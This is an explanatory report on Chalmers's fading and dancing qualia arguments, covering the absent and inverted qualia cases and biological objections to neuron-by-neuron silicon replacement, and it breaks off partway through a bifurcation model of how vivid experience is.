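# Fading, Disappearing and Dancing Qualia: Chalmers's Arguments that Functional Organisation Determines Conscious Experience

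## What the arguments are meant to show

The fading qualia argument and the dancing qualia argument are thought experiments about which physical systems have conscious experience. The philosopher David Chalmers presented them together in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) to defend the claim that a system with the same detailed causal organisation as a conscious brain has the same experience as that brain, whatever it is made of. In both, he imagines someone replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same work, and asks what would happen to the person's experience. He gave longer versions of the arguments in chapter 7 of *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

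Many philosophers now accept something like the claim. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* calls "mainstream functionalism" the currently dominant view and cites the 1996 chapter as a good example of it. On this view, a brain has a mind because of its detailed neuron-level processing. Ned Block, who was already arguing against functionalism in the 1970s, disagrees. According to Pelczar, Block thinks a mind needs the biology of an evolved organism, so a robot could copy every computational pathway in a human brain and have no conscious life.

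### Qualia and functional organisation

Qualia (singular *quale*) are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. For this report, it is enough to treat talk of qualia as a loose way of talking about mental states that there is something it is like to be in, as the lecture notes *Functionalism and qualia* do. There is something it is like to have a headache, but presumably nothing it is like to be a teacup. On this reading, qualia need not be extra objects in the head alongside thoughts and perceptions.

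Chalmers takes for granted that experience depends on the physical world in some lawful way, and asks which physical properties do the work. Some people have suggested biochemistry, others quantum mechanics. His own answer is *functional organisation*, the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. To specify one, you list a number of components, give each component a number of possible states, and write down the rules of dependence. The rules fix how each component's state follows from the previous states of all the components and from the inputs, and how the outputs follow from the previous states. If s_i(t) is the state of component i at time t, its rule has the form

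s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_1(t), …, s_n(t), input(t))

and the outputs have a similar rule. The specification leaves open what the components and their states physically are.

A toy device might have two components, A and B, each either on or off. A is on if B was off a moment earlier, and off if B was on. B copies A's state from a moment earlier. Left alone, the device cycles through four states: both off, only A on, both on, only B on. Two electrical relays could do this, or two people with flags.

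In Chalmers's terms, both the relays and the flag-wavers *realise* the organisation, because one can divide each system into parts and states whose causal relations match the rules. The match must be reliable, so two people who wave flags at random and happen to produce the right four steps would not realise the organisation. B's flag would have gone up even if A's had stayed down.

A *functional isomorph* of a system is a second system that has the same fine-grained functional organisation and is in the corresponding state at the time in question. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine what the system can do and is disposed to do; for a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. He requires corresponding states because a sleeping twin of his, for example, might share his organisation in a broad sense but certainly does not share his experiences. Similarly,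 two copies of the toy device follow the same rules but are not isomorphs when one has both components off and the other has both on.

Chalmers's *principle of organisational invariance* holds that if a system has conscious experiences, then every functional isomorph of it has qualitatively identical experiences. Experiences are qualitatively identical if they feel exactly alike, as two people's headaches might. The principle gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not imply that a creature with a different organisation feels nothing. It also does not imply that anyone could build an isomorph of a human brain.

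### Absent qualia: the population of China and the water pipes

The principle could fail in two ways. An isomorph of a conscious being might have no experience at all (the *absent qualia* hypothesis), or it might have experiences of a different kind (the *inverted qualia* hypothesis).

Block (1978) makes the best-known case for absent qualia in *The China Brain*, an excerpt from the longer paper *Troubles with Functionalism*. He argues against functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as pain is a functional state. He first imagines a body that looks human from the outside but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights on the wall show what the senses are receiving, buttons drive the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows the current state of the whole system. One man's job might be to wait until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the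 card to M. In a second version, a billion people in China do this work with two-way radios, satellites replace the bulletin board, and for an hour the country runs an artificial body as your brain runs yours. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether there is anything it is like to be this system, and functionalism appears to leave no room for that doubt.

In Block's version, each person handles one entry in a table of inputs and states. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the table would be far too long, since the retina alone can receive about 10^30,000,000 different patterns. Chalmers answers this in *The Conscious Mind* by having each person play one neuron, with radio links as the synapses. A pattern across a hundred million retinal cells then needs a hundred million people, rather than one for every possible pattern. The country would still need ten or a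 hundred times its population, which Chalmers does not treat as a problem. His version is the one that bears on the invariance principle, because its population shares the brain's organisation rather than just following a table that describes the brain's behaviour.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man opening and shutting valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. After the man turns the right taps, answers in Chinese come out at the far end. Searle was writing about understanding, and he says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Chalmers borrows the pipes as an example of something that most people would expect to have no experience. Searle argues that the pipes copy only the formal structure of the neurons' firing and lack the causal properties by which a brain produces a mind. But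 Chalmers defines functional organisation as a causal pattern, so the objection does not quite apply to it as stated. Searle must mean that the brain has some further causal power that the pattern leaves out, and whether it has one is the point in dispute.

Chalmers's first reply to all such cases is that brains seem just as unlikely to produce experience. Nobody who looked at grey matter would guess that it could produce the taste of coffee, yet it does. Block anticipated this reply. He says we know that brains have qualia because we have both brains and qualia, and this knowledge overrides any doubt about grey matter, but we have no such knowledge about a nation with radios. He adds that the system's designers built it to mimic us, so its design explains its screams better than pain does. Both points are fair, and they show that the system's behaviour is poor evidence that it feels anything,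 but they provide no evidence that it feels nothing.

A related worry is that functional organisation is too easy to achieve. The economy of Bolivia or a pail of water might have the organisation of a brain by chance, yet a pail of water is surely not conscious. Chalmers responds by calculating the odds. Suppose the organisation has a billion parts with ten states each. It then has 10^(10^9) overall states, and the system must reliably move from each one to the right successor. An arbitrary system has a chance of about 1 in 10^(10^9) of getting any one of these transitions right, so its chance of getting them all right is about 1 in (10^(10^9))^(10^(10^9)), which rules out the pail. For the same reason, the Chinese population would have to be organised very differently from a milling crowd to share a brain's organisation. If it were sped up by a factor of a million or so and shrunk to the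 size of a head, it would look a lot like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons.

Patients with blindsight function differently from people with normal sight, so they are not isomorphs of them, although the condition looks like a real case of absent qualia. They can tell apart things in front of them while apparently having no visual experience of them, but they lack the ordinary access to visual information that other people use to guide what they do. This difference in functioning first made people suspect that an experience was missing.

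### Inverted qualia: the violet and the marigold

The second hypothesis goes back at least to John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke imagines two men whose organs differ so that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in the other's, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they would sort the flowers equally well. Neither could discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into the other's body to look.

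Locke's two men behave alike, but he does not say that they share every internal functional detail. Later defenders of inversion, including Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan, went further and suggested that even functional isomorphs might differ, with one experiencing red where the other experiences blue. If so, organisation might determine whether a system has experience but not what that experience is like.

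The evidence for this stronger suggestion is weaker than it looks. One argument starts with a surgeon who crosses the wiring between your retina and the rest of your brain while you sleep. You wake up and say that the sky is red. Someone with this wiring from birth would learn to call the sky blue like everyone else, and the difference might never be noticed. Such people may even exist. Martine Nida-Rümelin has pointed out that two abnormalities of the retina, each of which causes red-green colour blindness on its own, could in theory occur together and leave someone with nearly normal colour discrimination but swapped colours. Chalmers accepts all this, because crossed wires are a difference in functional organisation. These people are therefore not isomorphs of the rest of us, and his principle allows their experience to differ.

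In Inverted Earth, another of Block's cases, kidnappers take you to a planet with a yellow sky and fit you with lenses that swap the colours back. Your internal organisation is the same as it was at home, and everything looks normal to you. This is what the principle predicts, so the case is not a counterexample.

### Natural possibility and the stand-off

Chalmers accepts that absent qualia are *logically* possible, because he thinks an isomorph without experience can be described without contradiction. That is enough to refute the theory that having an experience just is being in a functional state, but Chalmers does not hold that theory. His question is about *natural* possibility, meaning what the actual laws of nature allow. He gives the example of a plate that flies upwards when released in a vacuum above a planet's surface, which involves no contradiction but is forbidden by the laws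 of nature. Similarly, we can make sense of a world without relativity, but this does not refute Einstein.

The principle of organisational invariance is a proposed law about the actual world, so refuting it would require an isomorph with absent or inverted qualia that could exist under the actual laws of nature. Block's imagined case of the population of China does not show that such an isomorph could exist, and people's intuitions about the case differ. Experiment cannot settle the matter either, because the isomorph would say and do whatever the original does. Chalmers wants to break this stand-off. Block thinks the bizarreness of his case puts the burden of proof on the functionalist, since one should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence without independent reason to believe it. Chalmers doubts this but takes on the burden anyway.

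Chalmers had already tried an argument from simplicity. A law that ties experience to organisation, but only in biological tissue, adds a condition that explains nothing, as if Newton's third law made an exception for gold objects. He calls this argument somewhat tentative, and someone who already suspects that biological tissue matters will not accept that the condition explains nothing. With the replacement thought experiments, he attempts a more direct argument.

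### A reductio without proof

Each thought experiment is a *reductio ad absurdum*: assume what you want to deny, and show that it leads somewhere unacceptable. Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, sets out the first of them in three lines, here with "naturally" for Speaks's "empirically", a word Chalmers uses in the same sense:

1. If absent qualia are naturally possible, then fading qualia are naturally possible.
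2. Fading qualia are not naturally possible.
3. So absent qualia are not naturally possible.

If qualia faded, experience would grow fainter over a series of replacements while functional organisation stayed the same. The second argument has the same form but covers inverted as well as absent qualia. If either is possible, Chalmers argues, then so are dancing qualia, in which experience changes back and forth, without the subject noticing, as a switch moves control between two functionally identical circuits.

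The logic is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The first premise depends on ruling out the possibility that experience vanishes all at once at some tiny step. The second depends on the introspection premise, that a rational, attentive conscious being is not massively wrong about its own experience. Chalmers does not think he can prove either, and he notes that in this field one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that only one conscious being exists. He offers a plausibility argument that leaves room for believing in absent qualia, but only by accepting more implausible consequences than one might have expected. He compares the thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which refuted no interpretation of quantum mechanics but gave defenders of every interpretation an awkward case to explain.

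The replacement scenario predates Chalmers. Zenon Pylyshyn used it against Searle in 1980, remarking that on Searle's view a person whose brain cells were replaced by chips would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Savitt in 1982 and Cuda in 1985 used the scenario in arguments that resemble the fading qualia argument, and Cuda claimed that it makes no sense to describe someone as so mistaken about their own experience. The argument closest to dancing qualia is in Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?* (1994), which Chalmers came across only as his book was going to press. Zuboff imagines a surgeon who replaces half of your visual cortex with a gadget that affects the rest of the brain exactly as the old tissue did. He finds it absurd that one side of this page could look different while you went on thinking, talking and acting as though both sides looked the same, and concludes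 that sameness of function logically guarantees sameness of experience. Chalmers makes a weaker claim, granting that the mistaken subject is conceivable and arguing only that the laws of nature rule such a subject out. His conclusion can therefore be accepted even by someone who, like him, thinks that experience is a further fact beyond anything physical or functional.

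## Choosing the level of organisation and the replacement part

Chalmers has to specify what a neuron's replacement must preserve. Requiring it to preserve everything would rule out anything but another neuron, while requiring too little could produce a system with almost nothing in common with a brain. *The Conscious Mind* gives an extreme example of requiring too little, a description that divides the brain into just two components, the left and right hemispheres, each with states that depend on the other's. A very simple machine could share this organisation without behaving anything like a person, because the description leaves out the mechanisms inside the hemispheres that drive a person's behaviour.

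Philosophers call the level of detail in such a description its *grain*. Chalmers requires a grain that determines the system's dispositions, so he works with neurons, but he allows that a coarser level might be enough or that a finer one might be necessary.

The level of organisation must also be fine enough to fix what the person judges, because the argument depends on whether someone could be badly wrong about their own experience. Matching behaviour does not guarantee matching judgements. A perfect actor could do everything you do while thinking something else. A giant look-up table with a stored response to every possible input could also match your behaviour, although it reaches its responses in a quite different way and plausibly has no experience. Chalmers mentions both when he explains why his argument does not cover systems that match a person only in behaviour. A neuron-by-neuron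 copy is supposed to reproduce the inner process that leads from seeing a red shirt to judging that it is red.

Chalmers says that we should individuate behaviour "to some appropriate level of precision", but he does not say which level. His rule therefore does not settle whether you have done the same thing if you raise your arm a millimetre higher than you did yesterday, or answer a question a thousandth of a second later. One of the main objections to the replacement scenario starts from this omission.

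### The chip and its connections

In the first step, a silicon chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny *transducers* detect the electrical signals and chemicals that arrive from neighbouring neurons and turn them into a digital signal. The chip works out how the neuron would have responded, and *effectors* turn the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. Any method will do, such as looking up the answer in a table or simulating the neuron's internal processes, as long as every input leads to the output that the neuron would have given.

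Next, a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can communicate through an ordinary electronic link, so they no longer need transducers and effectors between them. As the silicon region spreads, the chips handle chemical signals only at its edge, and after the last replacement they need transducers and effectors only where they meet the body. Glial cells surround and support the neurons. If they affect what the brain does, Chalmers counts them as components and replaces them too.

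An effector needs a store of chemicals to release, and a neuron leaves very little room for one. Chalmers answers that a small store will do, because the argument needs the match to last only a few seconds. One could also imagine enlarging the whole system.

### Three units in neurons and in silicon

A toy example shows what a replacement keeps and what it loses. Suppose an animal has a pacemaker of three neurons, A, B and C, and that C makes a muscle twitch. We divide time into steps of ten milliseconds. A neuron counts as on if it fires during a step, and a replacement chip counts as on if its output voltage is high.

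| Unit | On at the next step if | How the neuron does it | How the chip does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C is off now | Fires by itself unless a chemical from C inhibits it | Output goes high unless the signal from C is high |
| B | A is on now | Fires when a chemical from A excites it | Output copies the signal from A |
| C | A and B are both on now | Fires only when A and B excite it together | Output goes high only if both signals are high |

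The cycle starts with all three neurons off. A comes on, then B joins it, then C. C's signal shuts A off, leaving B and C on, and at the next step all three are off again. The cycle takes five steps, or 50 milliseconds, and C is on for two of them. The rules also cover states outside the cycle. If a stray current leaves only A and C on, the next step has only B on, the one after that has only A on, and the cycle resumes. A chip that just replayed a recording of neuron B would match B in the normal cycle, but it would be the wrong replacement because it would keep its old timing after the stray current had changed the timing of the other neurons.

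The pacemaker has five connections: C to A, A to B, A to C, B to C, and C to the muscle. If you replace A first, its chip needs a transducer for the chemical from C and effectors that act on B and C, so three of the five connections cross between silicon and living tissue. When you then replace B, the connection from A to B becomes a wire, but the connection from B to C now needs an effector, so three still cross. After you replace C too, only the connection to the muscle crosses.

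The replacement preserves every rule in the table, as well as the twitch and the response to the stray current, but not the cell membranes, the signalling chemicals or the cells' need for oxygen.

Whether those losses matter depends on what the table left out. If a neuron can fire once or twice in ten milliseconds, and the muscle pulls harder after two spikes than after one, the table is too coarse to determine the behaviour. Giving each unit three states (no spikes, one or two) would solve this, but the system would then have 27 overall states instead of eight. If A leaks a gas that slowly makes B easier to set off, one could add the concentration of the gas as a fourth component, with its own states and its own rule. Chalmers does much the same when he counts glial cells as components, and the method works for any process that affects what the system does. But the replacement parts then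 have to reproduce the effects of the gas too, so each addition makes them harder to build.

The table also doesn't specify how long a step takes. A system that took a year for each step would follow the same rules, and Chalmers allows isomorphs that run at different speeds. But during the replacement, a chip has to keep up with the living neurons around it.

### What neurons do besides fire

Nitric oxide is a real gas of this kind. Godfrey-Smith (2016) points out in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that it diffuses through the brain and affects both the plasticity of synapses (the junctions between neurons) and the distribution of receptors there. Blood vessels and glial cells, as well as neurons, release it and take it up. The gas passes straight through cell membranes, so the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a silicon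 part would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. He takes this example from the philosopher Rosa Cao.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues against the idea that the same kinds of mental state can occur in systems with very different physical make-ups. Hilary Putnam thought in 1967 that this was overwhelmingly probable, but Cao thinks it is much less likely, because a part's function limits what it can be made of. She points out that the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

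Her biological examples also raise doubts about whether the neuron is the right unit to replace. A single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can produce local spikes and release transmitter while rarely affecting the rest of the cell. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, also carries signals between them, so one cannot simply remove the brain's energy supply and keep its signalling.

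Even a spike may have more than one function. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging metabolic by-products. Neighbouring neurons still receive these spikes. In a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth concludes that a perfect silicon replacement would need a silicon-based metabolism of its own. That goes too far, at least for Chalmers's purposes. The chip has to fire when the missing neuron would have fired, which requires a good enough model of the neuron's metabolism but does not require the chip to have a metabolism itself.

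But a chip that models a neuron must fit in the neuron's space and respond at the neuron's speed. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. If the chip has to do enough such computations, the laws of nature may leave no way to run the simulation in the time and space available. *Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on the replacement scenario, compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes much more powerful hardware than the console had if the emulation is to be faithful.

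Some brain activity does not belong to any one neuron. In his 2023 talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith gives the example of large-scale electrical rhythms, such as the brain waves that electrodes on the scalp pick up. He conjectures that felt experience depends on these diffuse rhythms combined with point-to-point signals between cells.

His evidence comes partly from flies. Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape across a fly's field of view and found a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second that seemed to go with attention to the shape. Reward affected the rhythm, and it became much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the large one. The researchers associated the small object with reward by using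 light to activate a reward circuit in the brain. The flies then attended to the small object more, and its flicker became synchronised with their own rhythm.

These experiments connect the rhythm with attention, but they do not show that it contributes to experience apart from its effect on what the fly does. *The Conscious Mind* had already made this point about Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that rhythms of 40 cycles per second are the neural correlate of experience. Researchers cannot measure experience directly, so they look for it through reports and behaviour. They therefore have reason to call a rhythm a correlate when it helps make information available for report and the control of behaviour, and Chalmers sees no reason to think it special where it does not. If he is right, the replacement parts must reproduce the rhythm only to the extent that it affects how the brain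 works. Godfrey-Smith also reports that Block asked him why we do not notice obvious effects on experience from electric lights, which constantly expose us to flicker that might disturb such rhythms. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, puts more weight on electric fields. Neurons can influence one another through the field around them, without a synapse. This process, called ephaptic coupling, is left out of the simple model of a neuron as a switch. Parra also suggests that quantum effects may matter, because xenon isotopes with different nuclear spins differ in strength as anaesthetics. This suggestion is much more speculative than the case for nitric oxide, and Parra accepts that the debate about large-scale quantum effects in the brain is far from over.

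### If the part cannot exist

Chalmers argues that the principle of organisational invariance would not be refuted if the laws of nature ruled out the chip. The principle covers only systems that are isomorphs, so it would not apply to silicon if silicon isomorphs were impossible. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that neurons do something no computer could calculate, though he finds little evidence for it. Searle once raised the possibility that a patient with silicon implants would slowly become paralysed. The principle would not cover this case either, because the patient would no longer share the original's organisation.

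Cao agrees about the logic and describes her argument as compatible with organisational invariance, because she asks only which physical systems could have the brain's organisation.

The conditional reply protects the principle better than it protects Chalmers's argument for it, which tries to rule out absent qualia by considering a series of partly replaced brains. Suppose a complete silicon isomorph could exist but a mixture of chips and neurons could not, perhaps because nothing small enough could pass signals between them. Someone could then believe that the silicon isomorph feels nothing without explaining what the mixtures feel. Chalmers replies that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those pairs. This seems reasonable, since a lack of space for effectors is little reason to think that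 the complete isomorph lacks experience.

There is also some evidence that signals can pass between living neurons and electronics. Seth notes that some researchers already connect living neural networks to ordinary computer inputs and outputs. The living cells in these systems still maintain their own metabolism, so the work does not test whether a chip could take over everything a neuron does.

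Chalmers's other argument for the chip is weaker. He points out that we already have artificial arms and legs, and that artificial eyes are on the way, and asks why we couldn't have artificial neurons too. But an artificial leg only has to support you and let you walk. Nobody expects it to reproduce the exchange of molecules among the cells of the missing leg, so its success doesn't answer the critics, whose doubts are about function at a much finer grain.

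Seth also objects more generally that we learn little about the actual world by just imagining a situation that we have good reason to think the laws of nature forbid. This has some force against Chalmers in particular, because his conclusion is about what those laws allow. But the objection depends on how good that reason is. In his essay, Seth describes a perfect silicon replacement as impossible and says that the thought experiment fails at the outset. In his journal article, he concludes more cautiously that the biological difficulties do not disprove the possibility of a conscious silicon brain, although they do show that nobody should take it for granted. The evidence supports the more cautious conclusion. Nitric oxide and protective spikes make an exact silicon neuron look extremely hard to build, but nobody has derived its impossibility from a law of nature.

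### If the part is only nearly right

Godfrey-Smith's objection would remain even if engineers could build a very good chip. He thinks it makes no sense to speak of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material. What a brain does includes how long its processes take and whether they happen together. If a chip takes a millisecond longer than the neuron it replaced, the new system is similar to the old one but not the same. The differences add up as the replacements continue, and the person's behaviour changes along with the processes inside. Godfrey-Smith argues that we then need not believe that experience stays constant. It could fade as the brain's functioning changes, as it does when someone falls asleep.

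Godfrey-Smith quotes Block on several mechanisms that might be impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, such as the slow spread of transmitter chemicals through the fluid between cells, and the direct connections called gap junctions, through which many kinds of molecule flow. Block then sets these mechanisms aside, grants that the replacement could work exactly as Chalmers describes, and maintains that experience might change anyway, whereas Godfrey-Smith does not grant that the replacement could work that way. His position is a form of functionalism, which Brunet, in *Minds, machines, and molecules*, classes as "fine-grained functionalism".

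Chalmers's best reply, which he developed in 1996, is that brains are noisy. It answers the worry that a digital system could never capture a continuous brain because, in some systems, a tiny rounding error grows into a large difference. Random fluctuations in a brain swamp any detail beyond a certain precision, say one part in 10^10, so no brain process can depend on finer detail. A simulation accurate to one part in 10^20 therefore does as well as the brain itself can reliably do. It may behave differently from the brain on a given occasion, but only in a way the brain might have behaved if the noise had been slightly different. Chalmers concludes that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating our cognitive capacities.

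In the toy pacemaker, noise might make neuron C respond anywhere from 9.8 to 10.2 milliseconds after A and B fire. A chip that always took 10.1 milliseconds would usually differ from the neuron in its timing, but each of its responses would be one the neuron could have produced.

Chalmers raised this passage when Godfrey-Smith gave his talk. Godfrey-Smith replied that neurons change as a result of their own activity. If you give a neuron the same stimulus repeatedly, it responds differently each time, and these changes are both noise and raw material for learning. The rules the brain follows are therefore always changing, and comparing single operations leaves out how the effects build up.

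He is right that a chip with fixed rules would not do. But the rules can include changes that depend on past activity. If each spike makes C slightly harder to set off, the designers can give C's chip a state that records recent spikes. The chip will still get the size of the change slightly wrong, so it matters how fast such errors grow. In a forum comment on Mogensen (2024), *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, MichaelStJules sensibly notes that human brains are noisy and differ a good deal from one another. Exact duplication therefore seems unnecessary, provided that the errors do not accumulate until the result no longer resembles a plausible state of a conscious brain.

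The short duration that Chalmers needs helps him somewhat here, because errors that build up over months of learning have little time to grow in a few seconds. Cao says that one might be able to ignore plasticity when duplicating a brain over hundreds of milliseconds, but that self-modification may matter even on shorter timescales, for instance in keeping the system stable. A short duration also doesn't prevent errors from building up across billions of replaced neurons.

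Chalmers's argument depends on a person whose experience has faded but who still judges it to be vivid. If the chips' errors only shift that person's reactions by a millisecond here and there, the person will make the same judgements as before and will still be mistaken about their experience. To avoid this, the errors would have to change what the person thinks about their own experience, so that someone whose colours had faded would at least stop believing that they were bright. Godfrey-Smith gives reasons to expect the person's behaviour to change, but no particular reason to expect this change. He might answer that he does not need one, because he only wants to show that the scenario does not compel us to accept Chalmers's conclusion.

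Chalmers's argument also has a gap. His remark about close approximations concerns cognitive capacities, whereas the principle of organisational invariance concerns experience and requires an exact match of organisation. To connect the two, he must also assume that systems with nearly the same organisation have nearly the same experience. This is plausible, but someone who thinks experience depends on delicate electrical rhythms could deny it.

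### What a finer grain costs

Mitchell Porter, who is sympathetic to quantum theories of mind, suggests in a comment on Parra's post that these biological details can be included in the organisation. He says the extra processes inside a neuron only require a simulation that is "a little more fine-grained than we used to believe necessary." Parra answers that "a little more" understates the extra detail needed, and expects that, past a certain level of detail, even some simple systems would take longer than the age of the universe to simulate. Parra also says that if consciousness is a substrate, a simulation that leaves out its finer levels cannot be that substrate. That is true, but a functionalist denies that consciousness is a substrate.

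Each step to a finer grain makes the principle easier to believe but shrinks the range of systems it covers. At the finest grain, the organisation includes every molecule in the brain, and the principle applies only to molecule-for-molecule copies. Almost everyone accepts that such a copy of you would have your experience, including many philosophers who think an unconscious copy is conceivable. But at this grain the principle does not cover silicon chips, the population of China or Searle's water pipes. If neurons are described only as on or off, the principle could cover all of these systems, but the description may leave out something that matters. Cao accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes us towards a "biologically chauvinistic" theory of the mind, on which only creatures with our sort of biology could have minds like ours.

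Chalmers's own rule limits which grain he can choose. If nitric oxide affects what a person would say or do over the next few seconds, its effects belong in the organisation; otherwise they do not. The choice of grain is therefore partly a question for neuroscience. It also depends on how precisely we describe behaviour. If a difference of one millisecond always counts, perhaps no two real systems are ever isomorphs, and the principle covers almost nothing. For the principle to have interesting applications, Chalmers has to allow some small differences between isomorphs, as he does when he appeals to noise.

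Even if the brain's functional organisation is described finely enough to satisfy the critics, artificial parts might still be able to reproduce it. Kleiner points out in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith thinks we may well be able to build something with brain-like rhythms, even though today's computer hardware lacks them. Chalmers's argument does not depend on silicon, which he uses as an illustration. If another device could do a neuron's job closely enough to preserve the person's judgements, he could replace neurons with that instead.

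## Replacing neurons one at a time: sudden loss or gradual fading

Chalmers begins the fading qualia argument by granting his opponents that absent qualia are naturally possible. He imagines an isomorph, which he calls Robot, that lacks experience because of its silicon chips.

### From Dave to Robot

Dave, the conscious person, is at a basketball game. Fans are shouting around him, the players wear bright red and yellow, the air smells of junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. Robot is at the same game, takes in the same sights and sounds, and behaves just as Dave does, but experiences none of it.

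A series of intermediate cases connects the two. The first has one chip in place of a neuron, the next has two, and so on until no neurons remain. Chalmers estimates that a brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so the series has about that many members, each differing from the next by a single neuron. Because every chip does what the neuron it replaced did, every member is an isomorph of Dave. They all cheer at the same moment and say the same things about the uniforms.

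We can think of the members as stages of one long operation or as separate people, each at his own copy of the game. Separate people are easier to think about, because the argument concerns what each person judges about his current experience and doesn't require him to compare it with earlier experience.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a version of the series that needs less room inside the skull. Tiny robots replace the neurons but only pass signals to and from a software simulation, which does the missing neurons' work. Once two connected neurons have both been replaced, the simulation also takes over the axons, dendrites and synapses between them. The signals would still have to travel out of the brain and back quickly enough.

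*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* lists three possibilities for what happens to consciousness as a person's neurons are replaced one at a time. It might vanish when the number of replaced neurons reaches some threshold, fade gradually, or persist throughout. Functionalists have to say that it persists. According to the paper, the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who reject functionalism about consciousness, have to say that it fades.

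If Robot, at the end of the series, has no experience, then experience must either vanish at a single step, which Chalmers calls suddenly disappearing qualia, or fade gradually.

"Fading" must include more than dimming. Dave's visual field might shrink from the edges, or he might lose his sight before his hearing. Either counts as fading as long as some members of the series have experience, but much less than Dave has. Fading may also end with a tiny step from almost no experience to none. Chalmers objects only to a drop from rich experience to nothing, which is one reason he denies that his argument is a version of the paradox of the heap.

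### Sudden loss

Suppose experience vanishes with the forty-billionth chip. The person with one chip fewer experiences the game as fully as Dave does, and the person with forty billion chips experiences nothing. Chalmers admits he cannot disprove this, but he finds it close to bizarre. Swapping that one neuron and its chip back and forth would make the whole experience, with its colours, noise and headache, come and go each time.

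In Chalmers's case, it is strange that a single neuron should control whether there is any experience at all, but the coming and going of experience is not so strange in itself. Mogensen points out that ordinary conscious experience may consist of separate frames with gaps between them, and VanRullen and Herzog have both presented evidence for this hypothesis. We would not notice such gaps, because we would have no experience while they last.

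The cut-off would also seem arbitrary. There is no obvious reason why experience should end when 40 per cent of the neurons have been replaced, rather than 25 or 50 per cent. The neuron whose replacement crosses the threshold cannot explain it, because a surgeon who worked in a different order would presumably cross it at a different neuron. But many thresholds look arbitrary until someone finds the theory that explains them. Nobody could have guessed from looking at water that it would freeze at 0°C. A defender of sudden loss can say that we lack the corresponding theory of consciousness.

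Chalmers's main objection to sudden loss is that it would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, unlike any found elsewhere. In all the fundamental laws known so far, he says, when one magnitude depends on another that varies continuously, the dependence is continuous. His claim allows for small causes with large effects. A slight push can topple a pencil balanced on its point, but the pencil passes through every angle on its way down. A glass of water at its freezing point turns to ice a little at a time as heat leaves it. Chalmers argues that such effects come from combining many gradual dependencies, and that combining continuous things cannot produce a discontinuity. So if experience depended on neurons in this way, there would be intermediate cases with intermediate degrees of experience, which means experience would fade rather than suddenly disappear.

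An opponent might reply that neurons are replaced whole, so there is no step between 39,999,999,999 chips and forty billion. Chalmers therefore suggests replacing the critical neuron itself a few molecules at a time. If experience still vanishes at a single step, then replacing a few molecules has eliminated all of it. If experience dims as the surgeon works through the neuron, then someone with one partly replaced neuron has faded experience. Chalmers needs only one such person, although there would be far fewer of them than in a series where experience faded evenly.

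### A model in which vividness collapses

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that Chalmers relies too heavily on continuity. They accept that a system governed by a continuous equation responds continuously from one instant to the next. But we are often more interested in where a system settles, and that can change abruptly. If you slightly tilt a slope with a marble resting in a shallow dip, the marble shifts slightly. If you keep tilting the slope, the dip eventually disappears and the marble rolls to the bottom.

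Their example, as Mogensen reports it, is the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where H measures how vivid a person's experience is and L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. L takes negative as well as positive values, so it cannot be a simple count. The left-hand side is the rate at which vividness changes.

Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. This happens when H = 0, and also, as the course notes *Combinations of Bifurcations* show for the same equation, when

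H² = ½(1 ± √(1 + 4L))

For L = −0.2, for example, the square root is about 0.447. The plus sign then gives H² = 0.724, so H is about 0.85, and the minus sign gives H² = 0.276, so H is about 0.53. The larger value is stable, so H returns to it after a small disturbance. The smaller value is a tipping point. H settles at 0.85 if it starts above the tipping point and falls to zero if it starts below.

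| L | Stable non-zero vividness | Tipping point | Is zero vividness stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | No, the slightest vividness grows |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 | Yes |
| −0.2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | Yes |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 | Yes |
| −0.25 | 0.71, about to disappear | 0.71 | Yes |
| −0.26 | None | None | Yes, and it is the only resting state left |

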